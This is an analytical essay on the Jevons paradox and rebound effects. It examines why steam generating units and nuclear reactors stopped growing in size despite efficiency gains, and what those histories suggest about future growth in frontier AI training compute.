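# When efficiency gains stopped producing bigger systems, and what this suggests for frontier AI training

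## How efficiency gains usually enlarge a technology, and what counts as a stop

When a technology becomes more efficient, people usually use more of it and often build bigger versions. The English economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic account in *The Coal Question* (1865), arguing that better steam engines would raise Britain's coal consumption. But some technologies have stopped growing. The largest steam generating units, nuclear reactors and particle colliders stopped getting bigger, airliners stopped getting faster, and the amount of lighting each home uses levelled off. Container ships and very large airliners also reached limits. In some of these cases efficiency kept improving after growth stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Jevons.

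Frontier AI training, the production of the most capable AI models, has so far followed the usual pattern, with developers putting more computation into their largest models as it gets cheaper. Whether that continues depends partly on whether the causes that ended growth in other technologies could also operate in AI.

### Jevons's argument

Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount Britain burned. He was answering contemporaries who thought Britain need not fear expensive coal because engineers would make each ton go further. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits in the iron trade rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron then falls, demand grows, and eventually so many furnaces are added that total coal use rises even though each ton of iron takes less. If coal use did not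 rise within the iron trade itself, Jevons expected cheaper iron to stimulate other trades that burn coal.

Jevons had figures for both engines and iron. Engineers rated a pumping engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. In the second edition (1866), he put the average at 5.6 million in 1769 and at 54 million for the Cornish engines of 1859, with 80 million for the best of them, and concluded that efficiency had risen at least tenfold in under a century. He was unsure whether the 1859 figures used a heavier bushel, of 112 pounds instead of 84. If they did, the best engine's duty was still nearly eleven times the 1769 average, though the average engine's was less than ten times. In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold, which implies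 that Scottish furnaces were making more than thirty times as much iron. Efficiency can hardly have caused all of that growth, since railways, bridges and machine building were creating new demand for iron in the same decades.

Jevons left household coal out of his argument. It made up about a third of consumption, and he thought that a family that burned less coal in its open grates would mostly save the difference. So he already limited his claim to uses where a cheaper product attracts new buyers.

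### Rebound, backfire and the basic relation

An efficiency gain means more output from the same money, energy or hardware, such as more light per watt or more computation per dollar. It also makes the technology cheaper to use, so people use it more, and part of the saving that a simple engineering forecast would predict disappears. Economists call that lost part the rebound effect. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if people respond to the cheaper cooling by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, the rebound is 10 percent. A rebound above 100 percent, which Jevons predicted for coal, is called backfire and means that total use ends up higher than before the improvement.

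The size of the rebound depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Many economists write it as a negative number, because price and use move in opposite directions. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, add a minus sign to their definition so that the number is positive. With this convention, demand is elastic when the number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

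Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, set out the formal link between elasticity and resource use. Let S be the useful work that people want (light, distance travelled, iron smelted) and E the energy it takes, so that efficiency is e = S/E. If a unit of energy costs P, a unit of useful work costs P/e. Doubling the efficiency therefore halves the price of the useful work, even though the price of energy has not moved. Now suppose that demand has a constant elasticity n. Useful work then varies as (P/e)^(−n), and with P fixed this means that S grows as e^n. Energy use is S divided by e, which gives

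E ∝ e^n / e = e^(n−1)

The n in the exponent is the growth in demand, and the −1 is the direct saving. The same algebra works for money or hardware if e stands for output per dollar or per machine.

Doubling efficiency multiplies resource use by 2^0.5, or 1.41, at an elasticity of 1.5, and by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, at an elasticity of 0.5.

| Price elasticity (n) | Useful work after efficiency doubles | Resource use after efficiency doubles | Result |
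|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | The full saving |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | Part of the saving lost |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | All of the saving lost |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | Backfire |

In the second row, the engineering forecast is a 50 percent saving but the actual saving is 29 percent, so about 41 percent of the expected saving is lost. For a very small improvement, the lost share equals the elasticity, which is why Gillingham and colleagues translate an elasticity of 0.5 into a rebound of 50 percent.

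The derivation assumes that the efficiency gain costs nothing and that n stays constant, but neither is generally true. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that an efficient condensing boiler cost a British household about £200 to £300 more than a conventional one, and a higher purchase price shrinks the rebound. Computing equipment, by contrast, has tended to get cheaper as it became more energy efficient. The value of n usually falls as people get closer to having enough. Once a home is warmer than about 22°C, for example, cheaper heat does little to increase demand for it. Demand for a technology can thus start out elastic and become inelastic, after which further efficiency gains lower resource use. Economists have measured this change in household lighting.

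Most measured elasticities are well below 1, too low for backfire. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell put typical long-run values for energy at 0.3 to 0.4, and Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in the research overall. Gillingham and colleagues were less sure about economy-wide effects through new inventions and higher productivity, which were a large part of what Jevons had in mind. Stern (2020) reviewed a decade of newer work on these economy-wide effects and found no definitive estimate but some evidence that they are large.

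Total use often rises even as efficiency improves. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (Magee and Devezas, 2016) examined 57 cases, mostly materials along with a few modern products, and found none in which technical progress was on course to reduce the total amount of material consumed. The rebound could still be modest, because growing populations and incomes also raise demand. Efficiency and total use have risen together through much of industrial history, but this is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth than it may seem.

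The evidence for computing is thin. Hull and Sattath found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that dominates AI. For rented cloud computing, they cite an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013 and more recent values mostly between about 0.5 and 0.94, so the estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, has no natural saturation point. That argument depends mostly on the condition that more computation keeps yielding better performance.

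### Total use and the largest system

The relation e^(n−1) gives total resource use but does not determine the size of the largest machine. Jevons treated the coal burned in a trade as the number of works multiplied by the average tonnage each one consumed. He attributed the increase in coal use to a growing number of furnaces, even though each one burned less.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell make the same separation in general terms, dividing the response to an efficiency gain into changes in the number of devices, their average size and how heavily people use them. In the bottom row of the table, people want 2.83 times as much useful work. An industry could supply it by building 2.83 times as many machines of the old size, by keeping the same number of machines but making each 2.83 times as large, or by running the existing ones for longer. Total resource use rises 1.41-fold in every case. Refrigerators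 already run all day, so an efficiency gain can only lead to more refrigerators or bigger ones.

Whether an industry builds bigger machines depends a good deal on economies of unit size, meaning that the cost per unit of output falls as a single machine gets larger. It also depends on whether customers want large machines. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, compared nine energy technologies, from oil refineries to light bulbs, and found that unit size grew fastest where these economies were clear and buyers wanted much the same thing.

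Wilson uses wind power to distinguish three levels of size. The unit is one turbine, and over about thirty years the largest new turbines grew from the kilowatt range to 3–5 megawatts. The site is the wind farm, which grew from a few megawatts to many hundreds. The total is all the turbines in operation, whose combined capacity was growing by more than ten percent a year. A limit at one level does not necessarily apply at the next. If turbine blades became too long to move by road, developers could still install more turbines on each farm or open more farms.

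The levels also grow at different times. According to Wilson (2009), industries start and sustain their growth by adding units rather than enlarging them. *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* reports that an industry's fastest growth comes up to 20 years after the increases in unit size. A technology's total can therefore be growing fast long after its largest machine has stopped growing.

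### Two kinds of stop

A period in which the largest machines stop getting bigger is, by itself, weak evidence that growth has ended. The largest wind turbines in Denmark grew very little for two decades from the late 1970s, but between 1997 and 2002 the largest models made by Vestas went from 0.7 to 3 megawatts. An observer in 1995 could easily have thought turbines had reached their maximum size. No fixed number of years separates a pause from a stop, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can identify what is limiting size.

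Whether efficiency kept improving while the largest size stalled matters just as much. A chart of record sizes doesn't show this, but only cases where efficiency kept improving directly test whether cheaper computation will go on producing larger training runs. In those cases, the supposed cause of growth was present without its effect, so something else must have intervened. Where efficiency stalled too, that cause was gone, so the end of growth is no evidence against Jevons.

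We can still learn from a joint stall how efficiency gains run out. Jevons knew that the steam engines he studied faced such a limit. A good ordinary engine of the 1860s burned about 4 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, one "improved to the utmost probable extent" would burn 2.5, and a theoretically perfect engine working between the usual temperatures would need 1.86. That left room for little more than one doubling of efficiency, unless engineers found a way to use hotter steam.

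Which group a case belongs to depends on which kind of efficiency is meant. A power plant can produce more electricity per ton of fuel but less per dollar because construction has become more expensive. Demand in the derivation above depends on the buyer's total cost, so cost efficiency is the relevant measure.

The six technologies are also a biased sample, since each was chosen because its growth stopped. They can show how a stop happens and what efficiency did afterwards, but not how often stops happen, so the fact that all six stopped is no reason to expect a stop in AI. Estimating the frequency would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome, such as every technology whose efficiency rose tenfold in a given century.

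Such samples are hard to find, as Wilson's study shows. Wilson gathered data on solar panels and mobile phones but left both out of the analysis because they were at too early a stage to show an overall pattern. For the rest, Wilson accepted a fitted S-shaped growth curve only where the data had already reached at least 60 percent of the estimated ceiling. These rules are sensible for fitting curves, but they exclude the technologies whose growth showed no sign of ending. Jevons's examples are instead biased toward growth, since steam engines and iron were the great successes of his century.

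### What a training run is

An AI language model consists of a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. A training run is the continuous computation that sets those numbers from data. Training compute is the total arithmetic in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) such as additions and multiplications. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text and other material. Post-training covers the later stages that refine the model, for instance by having it practise on problems with checkable answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements to post-training techniques.

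AI training takes place on a computing cluster, a large group of chips with network links fast enough for them to share one job. In the terms used for wind power, a chip is the unit, a data center is the site, and all the AI chips in use make up the total. The largest deployment is the largest training run, which matches none of these exactly. Developers can enlarge a run by adding chips or by training for longer, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, notes that they can also spread one run across several clusters. A record data center does not prove that there has been a record training run, because developers can use a bigger site for something else. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than twenty runs each month of the size used to train GPT-4,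 OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Developers also divide their chips between research, training and answering users' requests, a split that Epoch AI tries to estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A single smaller model does not prove that growth has stopped, either. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* (2025), but that comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when the experiments leading up to each model are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The largest runs were still growing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, shows training compute for frontier language models on a trend of roughly fivefold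 growth a year.

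## Steam generating units and the cost of building bigger

For most of the twentieth century, power companies made electricity cheaper by ordering bigger generating units. Wilson (2009), in *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies*, put the largest coal-fired units of 1910 at 5–10 megawatts (MW). By 1973, the Cumberland plant in Tennessee had two 1,300 MW units, and the largest coal units in service in late 2026 are about the same size. Fuel efficiency in new American plants also stalled, but Chinese engineers have since raised efficiency well above the old level without building larger units.

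### Why bigger units were cheaper

A steam generating unit consists of a boiler, a turbine and a generator working as one machine. The boiler burns fuel to turn water into high-pressure steam, which expands through the turbine and spins a shaft. The generator turns that motion into electricity, and a condenser cools the steam back to water for the boiler. Each unit runs independently, so a power plant can have one or several.

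The main saving from size is on construction. A boiler's capacity depends roughly on its volume, but the amount of steel in it depends more on its surface area, and doubling the volume of a sphere adds only 59 percent to its surface. Engineers approximate the result with the six-tenths rule. As Gordon explained in *Forward into the Past* (1992), a study of American power plants, the rule is that a 1 percent increase in capacity raises capital cost by about 0.6 percent. With C for capital cost and S for capacity,

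C ∝ S^0.6

Doubling capacity therefore multiplies the capital cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so the cost per megawatt falls by about 24 percent (1.52/2 = 0.76). A unit ten times as large costs about four times as much, so its cost per megawatt is about 60 percent lower.

Labour costs fell too. In Gordon's data, a plant with twice the capacity needed only about 45 percent more workers. Fuel savings depended less directly on size. Hotter steam at higher pressure converts more of the fuel's energy into electricity, but it requires expensive steel, and utilities could offset some of that cost by building larger units. Beyond about 250 MW, extra size did little to improve fuel efficiency.

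In 1948, 58 percent of new American units were smaller than 50 MW, and by 1987, 60 percent were larger than 500 MW. Wilson found that the size of coal units worldwide grew mostly between 1950 and 1970. Utilities expanded mainly by adding more units before 1950, and did so again once unit size levelled off in the late 1970s. The largest unit in Wilson's data, which end in 2000, is a 1,400 MW unit that entered service at the Zimmer plant near Cincinnati in 1991. Zimmer's owners had designed the plant to be nuclear and switched to coal when they faced a $3 billion cost overrun, so the original design may partly explain the unit's size.

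### A model of the cheapest size

If construction were the only cost, the cheapest unit would always be the biggest one anyone could build, but other costs rise with size. A larger unit has more parts that can fail, takes longer to cool down for repairs and heat up again, and leaves a bigger gap in supply when it stops. A simple model, using invented numbers and meant only as an illustration, combines the two effects.

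Suppose that capital cost grows as S^a, with a = 0.6 under the six-tenths rule. If output is proportional to capacity, capital cost per unit of output varies as S^(a−1), which falls as the unit gets larger. Suppose also that the cost of breakdowns and maintenance per unit of output rises as S^b, where b is positive. The total cost per unit of output is then

c(S) = A·S^(a−1) + B·S^b

Here A reflects the price of equipment and B the cost of breakdowns and maintenance. At the cheapest size, a slightly larger unit would save exactly as much on construction as it would lose to breakdowns, so the derivative is zero:

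−A(1−a)·S^(a−2) + B·b·S^(b−1) = 0

Moving the first term to the other side and dividing by B·b·S^(a−2) gives S^(b+1−a) = A(1−a)/(Bb), and so the cheapest size is

S* = [A(1−a)/(Bb)]^(1/(b+1−a))

Cheaper equipment (a lower A) makes the best unit smaller, because building big saves less on construction while breakdowns cost just as much. Fewer breakdowns or better materials (a lower B) make the best unit larger.

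When a and b are both 0.6, the outer exponent is 1 and the best size is two-thirds of A/B. In the table's starting case, the cheapest unit is 600 MW and its cost per unit of output is 100, of which 60 is for construction and 40 is for breakdowns and maintenance.

| Case | Cost at 300 MW | Cost at 600 MW | Cost at 1,200 MW | Cheapest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 105.6 | 100.0 | 106.1 | 600 MW |
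| A halved | 66.0 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 300 MW |
| B halved | 92.4 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 1,200 MW |
| Both halved | 52.8 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 600 MW |

All three changes are efficiency gains because they lower the cost of electricity, but the best unit size halves in one case, doubles in another and stays the same in the third. Total electricity use can still grow when units get smaller. If the price elasticity is 1.5 and the cost falls from 100 to 66, electricity use rises about 1.9-fold, and utilities would supply it with 3.7 times as many units, each half the old size.

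The cost curve is also quite flat near its lowest point. A generating unit half or twice the best size costs only about 6 percent more per unit of output, so an industry could build well past the best size before noticing it in its costs. Operators of large computing clusters face a similar trade-off, because more chips mean more failures.

### Trouble in the largest units

Gordon collected annual records for 401 American plants from 1948 to 1987, covering almost all of the country's fossil-fuelled steam capacity. At newly built plants, yearly output per employee rose from 8 million kilowatt-hours in 1948–50 to 39 million in 1966–68. It then fell to 13 million in 1986–87, although utilities were opening only about two plants a year by then.

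Fuel efficiency also rose and then fell. Engineers measure it by the heat rate, the British thermal units of fuel energy a plant burns to produce one kilowatt-hour, so a lower figure is better. The average for new plants improved from about 12,300 in 1948–52 to 9,800 in 1963–67, then worsened to 10,600 by 1983–86. New plants therefore converted about 28 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity at the start, 35 percent at the peak and 32 percent at the end.

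Gordon traces the reversal to equipment manufacturers. Before the Second World War, they ran each new design for a while and fixed its faults before attempting the next. After the war, while utilities were struggling to keep up with demand, manufacturers began planning the next design before they had any operating experience with the last one. Gordon calls this "design-by-extrapolation".

Many of the faults appeared only in service. Typical units of the 1960s used steam 100 degrees hotter than those of the 1950s, and corrosion increased fiftyfold. In large turbines, the centrifugal force on a 7-pound blade could reach 33 tons. Gordon, drawing on the historian Richard Hirsh, reports that units above 600 MW had up to five times as much downtime as units of around 100 MW. The economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose found a smaller gap for 1969–80. Units of 100 MW were available 82.8 percent of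 the time, compared with 62.6 percent for units of 900 MW, so the larger units were down a little more than twice as much.

Utilities also retreated from "supercritical" boilers, which work at more than 3,200 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which water turns to steam without boiling. These boilers made up 63 percent of new installations in 1970–74 but only 6 percent in 1981–82. Joskow and Rose's evidence suggests that increasing a unit's size from 500 to 900 MW reduced availability more than going supercritical did, so high pressure was probably not the main problem.

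To find out what the statistics missed, Gordon telephoned 24 plant managers, 12 in 1982 and 12 in 1990, at plants with far more or far fewer workers than the regressions predicted. Most thought that economies of scale had run out. One put the best size for a single unit at 600–650 MW, and another thought 1,000–1,100 MW was the most anyone could build. At the Sammis plant in Ohio, the workforce grew from 450 in 1978 to 860 in the early 1980s with no change in capacity, after three units installed between 1966 and 1971 developed serious maintenance problems.

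The Homer City plant in Pennsylvania shows how buyers responded. For its two 600 MW units of 1969, the company asked for a low price and specified little beyond temperature and pressure. For a only slightly larger 650 MW unit in 1977, it paid for reliability by requiring boiler tubes with walls a third thicker and a much slower flow of gas through the furnace.

These interviews are biased because in 1982 Gordon called only plants with too many workers, whose managers had a motive to blame the equipment. He noticed that managers of unproductive plants tended to blame outside forces, while managers of productive ones credited their staff and themselves. But the managers' complaints about large units match the availability figures, which do not depend on anyone's recollection.

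Gordon treated environmental regulation as a secondary cause. The faults began with equipment made in the early 1960s, but researchers usually date the utilities' response to regulation from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. Regulation did raise costs after that. At the La Cygne plant, for example, a scrubber to clean the exhaust gas took 40 to 45 people to run and maintain, about a quarter of the workforce. No manager attributed a larger share of staff to pollution control. Gordon concluded that regulation could explain at most about a third of the staff that existing plants added after 1968.

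### Counting reliability in the price

Most earlier studies had found that construction cost per megawatt kept falling with unit size, even among the largest units. Borum (1989), in *The Size-Reliability Tradeoff and the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units*, suspected that part of this saving came from lower quality. If large units break down more often, a study that ignores reliability overstates the savings from size, because some of the lower cost comes from building a less reliable machine.

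American averages for 1971–80 show how reliability declined with size. They use "equivalent availability", which counts running at reduced power as a partial outage.

| Unit size (MW) | Average equivalent availability (%) |
|---|---|
| 100–199 | 83.1 |
| 200–299 | 80.3 |
| 300–399 | 73.9 |
| 400–599 | 72.0 |
| 600–799 | 69.3 |
| 800 and above | 68.5 |

Lower availability alone would not have made large units a bad purchase. Under the six-tenths rule, going from 350 to 700 MW should cut the construction cost per megawatt by 24 percent. Availability falls from 73.9 to 69.3 percent, so each available megawatt would still be about 19 percent cheaper. For 350 MW to be the better choice, the true saving on construction must have been smaller than the rule implies.

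Borum tested this with data on 84 coal units that entered service between 1964 and 1974, estimating construction cost and reliability together because a utility chooses both when it orders a unit. Among units with low reliability, larger ones cost less per megawatt than smaller ones, but among very reliable units they cost more. Capital cost per kilowatt-hour was lowest for units of 300–400 MW with an availability of 85–90 percent. Existing units in that size range averaged 74 percent availability, so by this estimate utilities were buying units that were too unreliable as well as too large.

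The result covers only capital cost, which Borum put at about 40 percent of the cost of generation, with fuel at 50 percent and labour at 10 percent. Breakdowns raise the other costs too, because restarting a boiler wastes fuel and a utility with unreliable units has to build spare capacity. The sample also comes from the years when manufacturers were extrapolating most boldly. Later designs were more reliable, which in the model means a lower B and a larger optimal size, so 300–400 MW should not be taken as a permanent optimum.

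### Faulty machines or weak demand

Hirsh, whose history of the industry Gordon relied on, argued that the technical failure came before the economic one. In *Fifteen Years Later* (2013), he called it "technological stasis" and blamed it equally on faulty hardware and on the behaviour of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers. When fuel prices jumped in 1973, utilities had no better machines to offset the increase, so they raised their prices and customers cut back. American electricity use fell in a few of the years between 1973 and 2012, and grew by only about 2 percent a year over the whole period.

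The alternative explanation is that higher fuel prices and slower demand growth by themselves stopped units from getting bigger. A large unit makes sense only if customers will soon need its output. A utility with 10,000 MW of demand needs a new 1,300 MW unit after about two years if demand grows by 6 percent a year, but after about six years if it grows by 2 percent. Until demand catches up, the utility pays for unused capacity, so smaller units become attractive even if the large ones work perfectly.

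The timing supports Hirsh, because average fuel efficiency had levelled off by the late 1950s and the unreliable equipment dates from the early 1960s, when demand was still growing fast. Gordon found another sign that technology set the limit. Companies opening new plants between 1947 and 1950 installed two units per plant on average, and some installed three or four. They evidently had enough demand for one larger machine and would presumably have bought one if a manufacturer had offered it at a lower cost per megawatt.

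Gordon's findings on demand seem inconsistent. Annual growth in labour productivity at coal plants was 5.9 percentage points lower in 1968–87 than in 1958–68. Gordon's breakdown attributes almost none of this slowdown to utilisation, the share of capacity in use, yet the paper's conclusion lists falling utilisation among the four main causes. The discrepancy arises because lower utilisation took 1.9 points a year off productivity growth in 1968–78 and a recovery added 1.4 points in 1978–87, so the two mostly cancel out in the average. Weak demand therefore did slow productivity growth substantially in the 1970s, although this is only indirect evidence about unit size.

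If weak demand had been the whole explanation, unit size should have started growing again once demand recovered. Gordon's data end too early to test this properly. China is a better test, and fast growth in demand there did not bring back growth in the largest unit. Its electricity use grew enormously after 2000 and its power companies ordered many new units, but 1,000 MW was a standard large size in 2008 and still was in 2026.

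Weak demand may still help explain why American manufacturers never tried again to build larger units. At Westinghouse, one of the main suppliers, the rate of forced shutdowns after the first year of service fell from 9 percent for equipment shipped in 1965–69 to 0.5 percent for equipment shipped in 1980–84. In the model, such a fall in B should have made larger units worthwhile. By then, however, utilities were ordering few units of any size, and managers told Gordon that manufacturers short of orders were giving them less help with repairs. Most plausibly, technical trouble stopped the growth in unit size, and weak demand then removed the reason to resume it.

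### Efficiency gains without larger units

China came close to the Zimmer record in April 2022, when Pingshan Phase II, a 1,350 MW coal unit in Anhui Province, began commercial operation. *China's Pingshan Phase II Sets New Bar*, a profile in the trade magazine POWER, gives the unit's net efficiency, which excludes the electricity the plant itself uses, as 49.37 percent in a test that December. No larger coal unit appears to have entered service since.

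Pingshan's designers got the extra efficiency mainly from a new layout. The steam returns to the boiler twice for reheating, which improves efficiency but normally requires long, expensive pipes that lose heat and pressure. The engineer Feng Weizhong split the turbines into two sets, each with its own generator, and put the hottest turbines about 82 metres above the ground, next to the boiler's steam outlets. This shortened the pipes and allowed the plant to use established materials designed for steam at about 600°C. Pingshan counts as one unit only because a single boiler feeds both sets.

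The best American plants of the 1960s reached about 40 percent efficiency. Pingshan's figure would be roughly two points lower under the usual American method, which counts the heat that escapes in water vapour as part of the fuel's energy. Even after that adjustment, Pingshan uses about 15 percent less fuel per kilowatt-hour than those plants did, while the size of the largest unit has barely changed.

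Later projects have pursued efficiency at smaller sizes. The Yuncheng plant in Shandong uses steam at 631°C, and its first 1,000 MW unit entered service in June 2026. In *世界首台630℃二次再热百万千瓦机组投产发电*, 柴, 梁 and 李 (2026) reported a design efficiency of 50.05 percent and described the plant as the first coal project in the world above 50 percent. That figure appears to be gross, meaning it includes the electricity the plant itself consumes. The same report gives net coal use of 256.28 grams per kilowatt-hour, which implies a net efficiency of about 48 percent, slightly below Pingshan's. Both units were running by late July, according to the Xinhua news agency report *世界首台630℃超超临界煤电机组投运* (戴, 2026).

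Pingshan's developer has also designed a 660 MW unit, half the size of Pingshan, that it expects to exceed 50 percent net efficiency with the same class of materials. The developer had not yet received approval to build one when POWER described the plan. Other companies choose 660 MW units for ordinary plants. Global Times' *China's highest-altitude ultra-supercritical coal-fired power unit starts operations* (2026) describes a new plant in Qinghai with two 660 MW units, intended partly to balance the variable output of wind and solar power.

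The model may explain why better fuel efficiency did not lead to bigger generating units. Suppose fuel costs F per unit of output regardless of the generating unit's size, which is roughly true above 250 MW. The full cost is then F + A·S^(a−1) + B·S^b. F is constant, so it disappears from the derivative and has no effect on S*. Better fuel efficiency makes electricity cheaper, and people may use more of it, but this gives a utility no reason to supply it from a larger generating unit.

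Steam units are therefore a direct test only of whether gains in fuel efficiency make the biggest machine bigger. Demand depends on total cost, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the United States, the price of electricity relative to other prices fell by about a quarter between 1948 and 1968, then rose by more than a third by 1983. Cost efficiency there apparently stopped improving when units stopped growing, so the American experience is not evidence against Jevons. For China, the reports on Pingshan and Yuncheng show that coal use per kilowatt-hour fell, but they do not compare the full cost of electricity with that of older plants.

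### Fitting curves to maximum size

Some researchers have looked for a general pattern in how maximum size grows and levels off. Wilson fitted S-shaped curves to several energy technologies using the logistic function,

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

where y is size at time t, K is the ceiling, t0 is the date at which size reaches half the ceiling, and b is the steepness of the curve (unrelated to the b in the cost model). The time that size takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling is ln(81)/b. In the regions that adopted each technology first, this took 41 years for gas-fired units and 19 for jet aircraft, but only 11 for nuclear reactors. Wilson attributes the contrast to the strong cost advantage of large reactors and to the wide range of sizes that buyers of gas-fired units wanted.

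According to Wilson, Denmark's wind industry gained operating experience by building many small turbines first, while early programmes in Germany and Britain attempted large ones without enough experience and failed. *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* warns that it is risky for policies to push for big jumps in size before manufacturers have this experience. American manufacturers of steam units had decades of experience, but they made a similar mistake when they stopped waiting for results from each new size before building a larger one.

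Li (2008), in *Size matters*, went further and proposed using maximum unit size for forecasting. Li fitted logistic curves to the largest American generators of each type and found that maximum size came within 10 percent of its ceiling before cumulative capacity levelled off. If this held generally, a halt in the growth of unit size would be an early sign that an industry was maturing. But part of the pattern follows from the measures themselves, because cumulative capacity levels off only when companies have almost stopped building, and by then they have necessarily built their largest unit. Li described the laws as "still empirical", meaning that they summarise past data without explaining them.

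The bigger difficulty is that early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Long before t0, the logistic function is very close to K·e^(b(t − t0)), which is ordinary exponential growth. Doubling K and moving t0 later by ln(2)/b leaves that expression unchanged, so two curves with very different ceilings can fit the same early data equally well. Estimates improve once growth has clearly slowed. According to a simulation study that Wilson cites, data covering the first 60 percent of the rise, with 5 percent errors, fix the ceiling to within about 8 percent, provided that growth follows a logistic curve.

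Growth often doesn't stop at a fitted ceiling, or stops only for a time. Gas-fired capacity levelled off in the late 1970s, when governments thought gas was scarce and the United States restricted its use in power plants, and then began growing again. Wilson's curve for Danish wind turbines put the ceiling for average unit size at 1.8 MW, but developers in Denmark have since installed offshore turbines several times that size. A fitted ceiling reflects the conditions of the time, and it can move when engineers, governments or customers change those conditions. For AI training compute, which is still growing fast, curve fitting cannot give even a provisional ceiling, because the record so far fits a low ceiling, a high one or none.

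## Nuclear reactors and safety rules on size

Nuclear reactors grew much faster than coal-fired units and stopped at a similar size. A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, and most nuclear plants use that heat to make steam for the same kind of turbine and generator that a coal plant uses. Engineers rate a reactor by the heat its core produces, in megawatts thermal (MWt), and by the electricity the plant delivers, in megawatts (MW). The electrical rating is about a third of the thermal rating.

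The first utility-scale plant opened in 1956 at Sellafield in England with a capacity of 50 MW, according to Wilson. Within twenty years Germany had a 1,300 MW unit, and in 1984 a 1,500 MW unit entered service at Ignalina in Soviet Lithuania. The largest reactors now running are the two European Pressurised Reactors (EPRs) at Taishan in China, which deliver about 1,660 MW each. The record rose 26-fold in the first two decades, but by less than 20 percent in the 34 years between Ignalina and Taishan.

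### Why a larger core is harder to keep safe

Control rods can stop fission in seconds, but the core stays hot because the products of fission are radioactive and release heat as they decay. Walker, in *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history of American nuclear regulation, puts this decay heat at about 7 percent of full power at the moment of shutdown. For later times, engineers often use the approximation

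P(t)/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is full power, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. The table applies it to two cores after a year of operation. The smaller is typical of a small modular reactor, and the larger is the biggest that American regulators would consider in 1973.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | 250 MWt core | 3,800 MWt core |
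|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7% | 17.5 MW | 266 MW |
| One hour | 1.07% | 2.7 MW | 41 MW |
| One day | 0.47% | 1.2 MW | 18 MW |

An hour after shutdown, the large core can still boil away about 65 tonnes of water per hour, compared with about 4 tonnes for the small one. If nobody replaces the water, the core eventually melts.

Both cores produce the same decay heat per megawatt, but the large one is harder to cool because of the geometry that is also behind the six-tenths rule. For cores with the same shape and power per cubic metre, surface area grows only as P^(2/3), where P is power, so the heat that must cross each square metre grows as P^(1/3). It is about 2.5 times as high for the larger of these two cores. A small core can lose much of its decay heat through the walls of its vessel, while a large one usually needs pumps and a power supply. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami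 cut off the power supply and three cores melted, even though the reactors had already shut down.

The largest possible release of radioactive material also grows with a reactor's power. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory began to update the study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that their estimates were worse simply because reactors had become larger and held more fission products. The Commission never published the new figures.

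Safety experts had trusted a small reactor's containment building, a shell of steel and concrete, to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted through its vessel. Walker writes that this confidence faded in the mid-1960s, as manufacturers enlarged reactors without enlarging the containment in proportion. This left less space per megawatt to absorb heat and pressure. Experts also worried that a large molten core might burn through the concrete floor.

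The problem delayed two applications in 1966. One was for Indian Point II, a 916 MW unit near New York City that was three times as large as the reactor already on the site. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither of the two manufacturers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had a satisfactory answer. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not present it as a proven safeguard. The committee approved both plants after the manufacturers improved the emergency cooling, so large reactors could go ahead but needed more equipment.

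Experiments lagged behind the designs. The Commission planned a 50 MWt test reactor in Idaho where researchers would cut off the coolant, and hoped to have it ready by 1965. By the middle of that year, the main test had slipped to 1969. Indian Point II's core would be more than fifty times as powerful as the test reactor's, and some committee members doubted that a few tests at the smaller size would resolve much.

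### The 1973 limit on core power

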